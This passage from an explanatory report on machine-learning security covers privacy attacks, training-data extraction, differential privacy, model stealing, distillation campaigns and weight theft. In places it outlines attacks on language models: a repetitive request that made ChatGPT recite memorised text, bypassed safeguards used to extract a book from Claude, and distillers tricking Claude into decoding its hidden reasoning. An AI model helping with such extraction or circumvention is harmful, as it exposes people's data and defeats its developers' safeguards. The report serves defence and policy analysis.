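Whether this is a privacy breach is disputed. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected that most of what the attacker learns comes from the medical fact that the gene affects the dose. The attacker could draw the same conclusion about a patient whose record the researchers never held, and only withholding the science would prevent that. Including a patient's record adds to the risk only to the extent that the attack works better on patients in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues found that it was only about 4% more accurate for those patients. The distinction may not matter to a patient whose employer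 learns of her genetic condition, but it matters to an agency, because deleting her record would remove only the smaller part of the risk.

Model inversion now also includes attacks that recover a typical record of a given class. In most models that record is an average of many people, but in a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the average can be a recognisable portrait.

### Facts about the whole data set

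Property inference, also called distribution inference, targets the training data as a whole. Duddu and colleagues give the example of telling whether the ratio of men to women in the data was 0.1 or 0.9. The attacker trains one group of shadow models on data with each ratio, then checks which group the target model resembles. An attacker could use this on the benefits model to estimate what share of past investigations concerned people of a certain nationality. No claimant's record would leak, but a journalist might want to publish the figure even if the office wanted to keep it private.

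A model's predictions about a group can reveal more about individual members when the group is small. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues imagine a statistics agency that publishes a model to predict where housing will grow or decline. In a large city the predictions would describe thousands of homes, but in a small town an estate agent could combine them with other records to work out which few houses they refer to.

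### Getting a language model to recite

A language model can reveal much more than whether a record was in its training data, because its output is text. In training data extraction, the attacker has the model generate a large amount of text and then looks for passages that it seems to have memorised. One sign of memorisation is that the model assigns a passage a much higher probability than another model does, so looking for these passages is a form of membership inference.

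Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, for their 2021 paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They picked 1,800 passages of the model's output that looked memorized and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and a few had appeared in only one document. Some of the same researchers later found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs many times in the training data, and when the attacker supplies more of the text that precedes it.

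Developers train chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing text, which hides memorised passages but does not remove them. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used a simple repetitive request to make ChatGPT abandon its usual behaviour, and extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. OpenAI has since blocked that request. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that they had recovered almost 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. They recovered 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

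The book results show how much a large model can store, but not how likely it is to reproduce a claimant's letter, because a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and extracts while the letter appears in the office's files once. The risk grows when an agency fine-tunes a model on its own case files, because it then trains on a small set of records, often several times. Templates and copied emails can add to the risk by repeating one person's details in many files.

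### Models trained on health records

Some medical models work like language models, but instead of words they read a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, and predict what comes next. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one called EHRMamba2, trained on a public set of de-identified American hospital records. They gave it part of a patient's history, without any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and checked whether its continuations included that diagnosis.

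Age and sex alone revealed little. Scores for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness were between 0.55 and 0.62, and the model never predicted any of them in more than 30% of its continuations for a patient. With the first 50 codes of the patient's history, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. For 202 patients, the model then predicted mental illness in more than 30% of continuations, and it was correct for 72% of those patients.

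High scores alone do not prove memorisation, because a model may infer illnesses from a patient's history, as good doctors can. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a sensible inference. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged the second case for further tests because the prompt had no clear sign of alcohol abuse, but alcohol is a common enough cause of falls that this may also be ordinary inference.

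In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by comparing patients in the training data with similar patients left out of it. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the histories of 228,508 patients from the same public records. When it had to reconstruct the next 100 codes of a history, it did at most 0.7 percentage points better for training patients. When they gave it just enough of a history to identify one patient, it produced a hidden diagnosis of depression in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others.

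The researchers' most sensitive test used canaries, which are random facts planted in the data that medical knowledge can't predict. The researchers added the label A or B at random to the end of each patient's history and trained a second model. Its score at recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for patients outside the training set. The model had memorised too little to identify any one patient's label reliably. A deliberately overfitted model, trained on only 1,000 patients, recovered nearly all of their labels.

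The estimate of 3.6 bits per weight helps to explain the contrast. If it holds for medical codes, a model of this size could store about 180 million bits, or fewer than 800 for each of the 228,508 patients. An average history has 1,269 codes and would take up about 15,000 bits. With only 1,000 patients, the same model could store 180,000 bits per patient, more than enough for an average history. This could be the case for a small hospital that trains a large model on its own patients. The results also apply only to the attacks that Stibbe and colleagues tried. Their prompts for depression were deliberately short, and the model's continuation may have ended before the point in a patient's history where the diagnosis appeared.

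### Foresight

The largest model of this kind belongs to the English health service. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records cover more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The pilot ran entirely inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computer system for approved researchers, according to a May announcement by NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025). It aimed to predict events such as heart attacks and hospital stays early enough to prevent some of them.

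The project stopped within weeks. Many of the records came from family doctors (GPs), who had supplied them for Covid-19 research. On 29 May, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) emailed NHS England to recommend a pause, according to *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025). The committee said nobody had told it that the data would train an AI model, and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The college's chair issued a supporting statement (RCGP, 2025). On 4 June, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reported that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

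The two sides disagree about whether the project had proper approval. NHS England told Digital Health News that a professional advisory group of GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement. The campaign group medConfidential complained that the advisory group's public minutes never mention the AI model, and that the agreement covered Covid-19 research from 2020, three years before Foresight began. Its complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), also disputes that the records no longer count as personal data. NHS England had removed names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but each person's events remained linked, with their dates. A woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only one in England with those three dates, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could find the rest of her history.

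This argument applies to the underlying records. An attacker who had only the model would also need it to have memorised the person's history. Membership inference would be pointless, because nearly everyone in England is in the training data. The threat would instead be someone who enters the events she knows about a person and asks the model for the rest. The research on American hospital records suggests that a model trained on so many patients would memorise little about most of them, but this is least reassuring for people with rare histories. New Scientist reported in May 2025 that the team had not yet tested whether Foresight memorised its training data. An expert told the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, that nobody has worked out how to build generative health models that protect privacy.

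There is no evidence that anyone extracted a patient's data from the model. The main protection was the closed environment. Only approved researchers could query the model, the model could not leave the environment, and NHS staff checked results before release. These controls would no longer help if NHS England released the model to hospitals, where thousands of people might query it.

Foresight still seems to be on hold. NHS England's project page, last edited in July 2025, describes the research as "currently paused". The organisation's data advisory group heard an update in a confidential session that August, but the minutes give no details (NHS England, 2025). In September, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). Neither body seems to have published a conclusion.

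### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Ordinary statistics can also leak private records, a problem that led the US Census Bureau to make the largest government use of differential privacy. By law, the Bureau cannot reveal anyone's answers, but it publishes billions of totals, many for single census blocks, which may hold only a few people.

Suppose one table for a block with three residents shows a man of 34, a woman of 34 and a woman of 71. Another shows that the man and one of the women are White and the other woman is Asian. A third shows that the only resident over 65 is White. The younger woman must be Asian, though no table shows this directly. A computer can treat every published total as an equation and search for the set of individual records that satisfies all of them.

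The Census Bureau carried out a reconstruction attack on its own 2010 census, and John Abowd, then its chief scientist, described the results in a 2021 court declaration. His team reconstructed the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308.7 million people in the census. Of these records, 46% matched a real record exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be wrong by a year. The team then looked for the same block, sex and age in commercial databases, which contain names. This put names to 138 million records, and 52 million of those names were right, or 17% of the population. With better outside data, the number of correct names could have reached 179 million.

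In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected that the Bureau had no control group. In a block with many residents, an invented 34-year-old woman will often match a real one. They generated ages and sexes at random and found that 52.6% of the invented people matched a real resident of the block. If a guesser also gave everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, that guess would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

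Abowd and colleagues replied in 2023 with a new analysis, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They showed that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the published tables allow only one solution (with ages in bands instead of single years). An attacker can tell this from the tables alone and so knows which reconstructions to trust. They also tested people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, for whom the guessing strategy must fail. Of these people, 3.4 million lived in a fully reconstructed block and had a combination of sex and age that was unique there. An attacker who knew their name, address, sex and age could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

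This answers the objection about chance, because a guesser who always chose the majority would be wrong about all of these people. But it also narrows the claim, because the strongest evidence concerns about 1% of the population, far fewer than 52 million people, and the attacker learns only their race and ethnicity. A family that is the only one of its ethnicity on the street may still have expected the Bureau to keep that information secret.

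### Differential privacy

In 2010 the Bureau had protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what is released. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as publishing a total with noise added, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

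Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

A small ε means that the results look almost the same with or without the person.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Whatever method the attacker uses, there is some set of outputs that leads her to answer "member". Call it S. If the person's record was in the data, the chance that she says "member" is Pr[M(D) is in S], her true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is Pr[M(D′) is in S], her false-positive rate. Therefore

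true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

| ε | e^ε | Most members she can find with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | No useful limit |

At ε = 1, the attacker with 100,000 candidates would name 99 people wrongly and at most 3 correctly. The bound holds even for attacks not yet invented and for an attacker who already knows every record in the data except one.

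To train a model with differential privacy, a program limits how far each record can shift the weights and then adds noise. In the worked example, the honest claim's changes to the weights had a combined size of 0.21. If the office allows at most 0.1, the program shrinks every change by about half before adding the noise. Waheed and colleagues list this training method as a defence against membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction. It defends against leaks that depend on the person's own record, but it can't stop an attacker from using a general pattern, such as the link between a gene and a dose, unless the noise destroys the pattern. Waheed and colleagues also say that no defence guarantees protection against property inference. An attacker can still learn the share of women among 10,000 claimants, for example, because that share depends on all the records and differential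 privacy hides only the effect of each one.

### What ε = 19.61 means

The Bureau released the 2020 redistricting data, the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, with a total ε of 19.61. At that value the bound is useless, because it would start to limit an attacker only if she made fewer than one false accusation in 330 million, roughly the population of the United States.

The real protection is probably better, partly because the Bureau got its number by adding 17.14 for the tables about people to 2.47 for those about housing. Each of these is itself a total over many tables, from the whole country down to single blocks. The sum applies to an attacker who makes perfect use of every table at once and knows everyone else's answers. An estate agent with a commercial database is in a much weaker position.

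Converting the noise into a value of ε also understates the protection. The Bureau used noise that follows a bell curve and measured it on another scale, ρ, with a total of 2.63. The conversion to ε includes a tiny allowance, one in ten billion, for outcomes outside the bound. With this noise, the best possible attack is equivalent to distinguishing two bell curves whose centres are about √(2ρ) = 2.3 standard deviations apart. An attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives must set the threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the lower centre, which is 0.8 above the higher one, and so finds about 21% of the targets. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* (Su, Su and Wang, 2024) uses a more careful version of this calculation. A limit of 21% is much better than none, but it is not strong. In the example with 100,000 candidates, the attacker could name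 up to 210 people correctly and 99 wrongly.

### What the noise costs

A smaller ε requires more noise, which distorts small counts the most. An error of 3 people hardly matters in a town of 10,000 but changes the count for a block of 6 by half. Researchers who study small areas and small ethnic groups were among the strongest opponents of the Bureau's plan, though those areas and groups also include many of the people whom the 2010 tables exposed.

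Trained models have the same problem, because limiting each record's influence prevents a model from memorising rare cases. By Feldman's argument, the model will do worse on people who resemble those cases. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues also trained differentially private models and simulated their use on patients. The settings that stopped the attack also produced worse doses, which raised the simulated patients' risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

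Larger data sets ease the trade-off, because the same amount of noise hides each record among more. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch at ε ≤ 2. Google's tests found no sign that the model reproduced its training data, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately, so a person whose details appear in many documents gets weaker protection than ε ≤ 2. A benefits office that wanted to protect claimants would have to treat all of each person's claims and letters as a single record and add enough noise to hide them together.

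## How is a model stolen, and what does a government lose?

Differential privacy hides the people in the training data but not the model. An attacker may want the model itself because it cost a lot to build or contains a rule that the agency keeps secret. With only query access, she can calculate the weights from the model's answers or train an imitation on them. Both are forms of model extraction. She can also take the file that holds the weights, which requires an intrusion, a dishonest insider or access to the hardware.

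### Solving for the weights

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe extraction as solving a system of equations. The attacker knows what she sent and what came back, and the weights are the unknowns. For a model with two inputs that returns its score p, the formula for the score can be turned around to give

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each answer therefore supplies one equation, and three well-chosen queries are enough.

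| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

She can check her copy with a fourth query. The copy predicts a score of 0.269 for the input (1, 1), and the real model should return the same score. A model of this kind with n inputs has n weights and a constant, so it takes n + 1 queries to copy. The benefits office's original fraud model takes four queries, and the version with 100 inputs takes 101. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that the method worked on commercial services. They copied models hosted by Amazon with no more than about 1,500 queries each.

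### Exact copies of large networks

In a neural network, each combination of units that are on or off gives a different set of equations. The attacker has to find the inputs at which each unit switches, then work back through the layers. Small errors in one layer spoil the calculation for the next. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a network with 100,000 weights almost perfectly, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight. At that rate, a language model with 13 billion weights would take 390 billion queries, and nothing suggests that the method would work at that size. The method also needs very precise numerical outputs, whereas a chatbot returns words.

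Part of a large model can be easier to steal than the whole. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers, perhaps 1,024 of them, into a score for each of some 50,000 possible tokens. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many prompts the attacker sends. An attacker who collects enough lists can count those ways, which reveals the layer's width, and then reconstruct its weights up to a change of coordinates.

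*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The companies running the models did not show users the full list of token scores, but they did show the few highest probabilities and let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to rebuild the list, from which they recovered the layer. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features the attack had used. The researchers did not obtain a working model, because the last layer can't answer questions without the others.

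### Training an imitation

Someone who only wants a model that behaves like the original doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" to reproduce them. For the fraud model, the training rule stays the same except that the teacher's score t replaces the investigators' label:

new wⱼ = old wⱼ − η(p − t)xⱼ

A score of 0.87 is more informative than a label of 1 or 0 because it also shows how suspicious the claim looked. In distillation, a language model is trained to predict a teacher model's text one token at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

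Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, explains that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller system that costs less to run. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

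The most valuable material is the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes an OpenAI study in which student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries.

### The accusations of 2026

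In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven developers. The report's counts cover different periods, so they cannot be used to rank the developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
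|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives a smaller figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges, from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June. That count covers 22 April to 5 June and overlaps with the later count, so the two can't be added.

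Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to its September report, the developers used resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities, sometimes with stolen credit cards. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Claude returned a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, and software could send that reference back later to continue a conversation. To get the reasoning itself, the developers sent the reference in a new conversation and had Claude turn it back into text.

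OpenAI found a similar campaign in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but was not sure whether all the operators belonged to one group. It did not say how many requests worked.

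The US government took up the companies' complaint. In a memo of 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of surrogate accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and said distillation was the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement.

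The advisory's dates can't all be right. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used those two models for later versions.

### The reply from China

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* summarises its argument that distillation is a neutral method used everywhere, and that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to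 a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the model's design, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the outlet's term for AI.)

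The charge of a double standard has some merit. Music Business Worldwide reports that music publishers are suing Anthropic for copying song lyrics to train Claude, which the company defends as fair use. But the ministry's reply mostly defends distillation in general, and the American complaint also concerns false identities, stolen payment cards and hidden reasoning. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses and on account data that in some cases matched the public profiles of senior staff. The underlying logs are private, so outsiders can't check them.

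It is also unclear how much the copying achieved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that stopping distillation would mainly affect the later stage of training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while limits on computing power would affect the long first stage. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expected the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot could not build its flagship models from Claude's answers alone.

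### Taking the weights

A thief who takes the weights can run the model without limits on queries, retrain it and remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the standard study of this risk, from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and physical entry. It also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop.

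| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
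| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with help from national security agencies. In the nearer term, it advised keeping the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and designing the software that uses them so that it can't leak them. The levels are based on the judgement of security experts, because nobody can test a site's defences against a billion-dollar spying operation. RAND was writing about the leading AI companies, but an agency that runs a supplier's model on its own servers also holds a copy of the weights, which a thief will target if it is the least protected.

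In January 2024, an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral leaked the model's weights online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. An agency with a licensed model is in the same position as that customer, and one careless or resentful employee could leak the weights.

Hardware can leak weights too. A processor's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is multiplying. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recorded these signals from small chips and recovered the design and weights of the neural networks running on them. The attacker needs to get close to the device, which is difficult if it is in a data centre and much easier if it is a camera on a border fence.

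### What a public body loses

A secret threshold can be worth more than the rest of the model. For example, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues imagine a loan broker who learns the risk score below which loans avoid debt collection, and uses it to offer lower rates than other brokers.

Suppose the threshold is 0.62, and the broker can see each application's score and whether it falls above or below the threshold. If he starts at 0.5 and halves the remaining range each time, he can locate the threshold to within 0.01 in seven queries. If he has also copied the weights, he knows which answers on the form would bring a risky borrower below it. Loans could then cluster just under the threshold, where the agency has chosen not to review them. The agency can move the threshold in a day, but the broker can find it again with seven more queries.

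Stolen weights can also contain personal data. An agency that has fine-tuned a model on case files should treat the weights as equally sensitive, because a thief can run the extraction attacks described in the previous section without limit or monitoring.

If the model belongs to a contractor, the agency loses something it had promised to protect. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year. A contractor may also sue, raise its prices or refuse to let the agency run the next model on its own computers.

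How well the law protects a model depends on how someone obtained it. Weights, thresholds and training methods can be trade secrets if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. US trade secret law forbids acquiring them by bribery, theft or misrepresentation, but it expressly allows reverse engineering. Someone who works out a model from answers she was entitled to receive may have done nothing unlawful, while someone who used 5,000 false accounts would have a weaker defense. Terms of use can forbid distillation, but they bind only those who accepted them. Copyright covers code that people wrote, but whether it covers weights is unsettled. Within the United States, it doesn't apply to works by federal employees. A patent protects a method even against someone who invents it independently, but the owner has to publish the method to get the patent.

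A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly, and that this was why US companies had lobbied instead of suing. The US government can also use sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened for distillation that crosses into theft of intellectual property, according to Khaleej Times.

Military and intelligence agencies can lose an advantage over their rivals. If a hostile state copies a model that finds vehicles in satellite images, it can practise hiding its vehicles from the copy. For general-purpose models, Anthropic argues that foreign developers can put copied skills into weapons, surveillance and hacking systems without the original safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument and uses it to support limits on chip sales to China, but its September report offers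 some evidence on safeguards. According to the report, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because of the model's protections, and its employees switched to models they thought had weaker ones.

Government data can also leak through a distillation campaign against somebody else's model. Anthropic reports that a user probably affiliated with China's army gave Moonshot's Kimi surveillance footage of one person, some of it from cameras outside military sites in Chengdu, and that Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek forwarded requests that contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Both users had chosen a Chinese service, but their data went to an American company. An agency that buys AI through a reseller runs the same risk unless it can confirm which model answers its requests.

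### Limiting and watching queries

Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recommend monitoring the query interface for misuse. This protects large models best, because copying them takes many queries. A limit of ten queries a day would not stop someone from copying the fraud model, which takes only four queries.

Attackers can also divide their queries among many accounts. Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. In the campaign against OpenAI, the average was about four requests per user. No reasonable limit on a single account would have caught either campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to compare activity across model developers, cloud providers and resellers. A benefits office is better protected because it can tie each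 query to a verified person, but a gang with stolen identities could still spread its queries.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers make poor training data. That may suit a company selling a chatbot, but a public body that did this would sometimes suspect the wrong applicants and misinform them about their benefits.

### Giving less away

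Rounding the scores does little to protect a simple model. If the two-input model rounds to two decimal places, the attacker calculates weights of 0.99 and −1.99 instead of the true weights of 1 and −2. With one decimal place, she gets 0.85 and −2.20. That copy is still useful, and more queries would improve it.

Returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" helps more. The attacker then has to search for inputs on the boundary between the two answers, and can locate one to within a thousandth of the starting range in about ten queries. A model with 100 adjustable inputs requires 100 of these points, or roughly 1,000 queries instead of 101. The points reveal where the boundary lies but not the exact scores, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to avoid being flagged.

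For language models, the equivalent is to hide the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would yield 8,640 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer. A low success rate protects better against distillation than against prompt injection, because a distiller needs thousands of examples, while one successful injection can empty a mailbox. However, attackers can still see the final answers, and a student model can learn from those too.

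### Marking the copies

A watermark helps an owner prove that someone has copied a model. In one design, the owner plants a backdoor by training the model to give arbitrary answers to a few secret inputs. If the benefits office chose 20 secret claims and assigned each a random yes or no, an unrelated model would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20. The three-input model couldn't carry this watermark because its four weights can't store 20 arbitrary answers.

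The owner of a language model can watermark its text by making the model slightly favor certain words, a preference only the owner knows how to test for. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that a student model trained on such text picked up a trace of this preference. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the trace with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Someone copying a model can weaken the trace by rewording the text before training on it.

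A watermark helps only after a model has been copied. The leaked Mistral model had one, according to the company's chief executive, but strangers still downloaded the weights. A watermark is most useful to an agency when it identifies which contractor or office leaked a copy.

### Protecting the weights

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. Limiting how fast data can leave the servers also makes large models harder to steal. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a thief would need almost three years to send out at a gigabyte a day. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

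Differential privacy does not help against any of these thefts. If the benefits office had trained its two-input model with added noise, the weights might have come out as 1.1 and −1.8, and three queries would recover those numbers just as exactly. A limit on outgoing data does not protect a model that small either, since an employee could memorise it. The office can restrict who sees the weights, but it has to assume that a determined applicant may eventually work them out.

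## Why do these attacks differ from ordinary software intrusions?

The benefits office takes claims through a website, and the web server behind it can have flaws of its own. Suppose the server reserves space for 64 characters of a claimant's name but copies in whatever she types. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses the extra characters well can make the server run her own code. Neither she nor a claimant who fools the fraud model needs a password, since both use the public form. But the memory error gives the attacker control of the server, while fooling the model gives the claimant a low score on one claim.

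A programmer can fix the memory error by adding one line of code that rejects names longer than 64 characters. That line stops every attack of this kind and inconveniences almost nobody. The fraud model can't be fixed this way because, in the version with 100 inputs, all the weights contribute equally to the weakness, and the office needs all of them to catch fraud.

| | Memory error in a web server | Model open to evasion | Model with a backdoor |
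|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flaw lies | In a few lines of code | Across the weights | In the weights, or in code that runs with them |
| Access an attacker needs | A connection to the server | The ability to submit an input | A hand in the training data, training or supply, then the ability to submit an input |
| Can a reader of the code find it? | Often | No, because the code is sound | Sometimes, but an attacker can hide some backdoors |
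| Can the owner patch it without side effects? | Usually | No, because retraining changes other answers | Only by training a new model from clean data |
| Traces of an attack | Crashes, new files, odd connections | An input that may look like any other | An input with a trigger that nobody knows to look for |
| Can anyone certify that it is gone? | Yes for this flaw, rarely for the whole server | Only for changes up to a stated size | Not in general from the finished model |

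### Finding and fixing a flaw

People and programs can find conventional flaws by reading code. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that reads a program, guesses where it might fail and tests the guesses. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. (The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.)

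A model's weights are much harder to read than source code, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit them as they often can open-source software. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, explains that a model's flaws come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers therefore find it hard to predict these flaws before training is complete, and afterwards there are too many possible inputs to test.

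Fixing a flaw in a model can also create new errors. Suppose investigators discover a fraudulent claim that included a forged employer letter. The claim shares a bank account with two others and has one change of address. Because of the forgery, the three-input model gives it a score of 0.48, below the 0.7 that triggers an investigation. The office retrains the model on this claim with the correct label, and after four training steps the score is 0.74.

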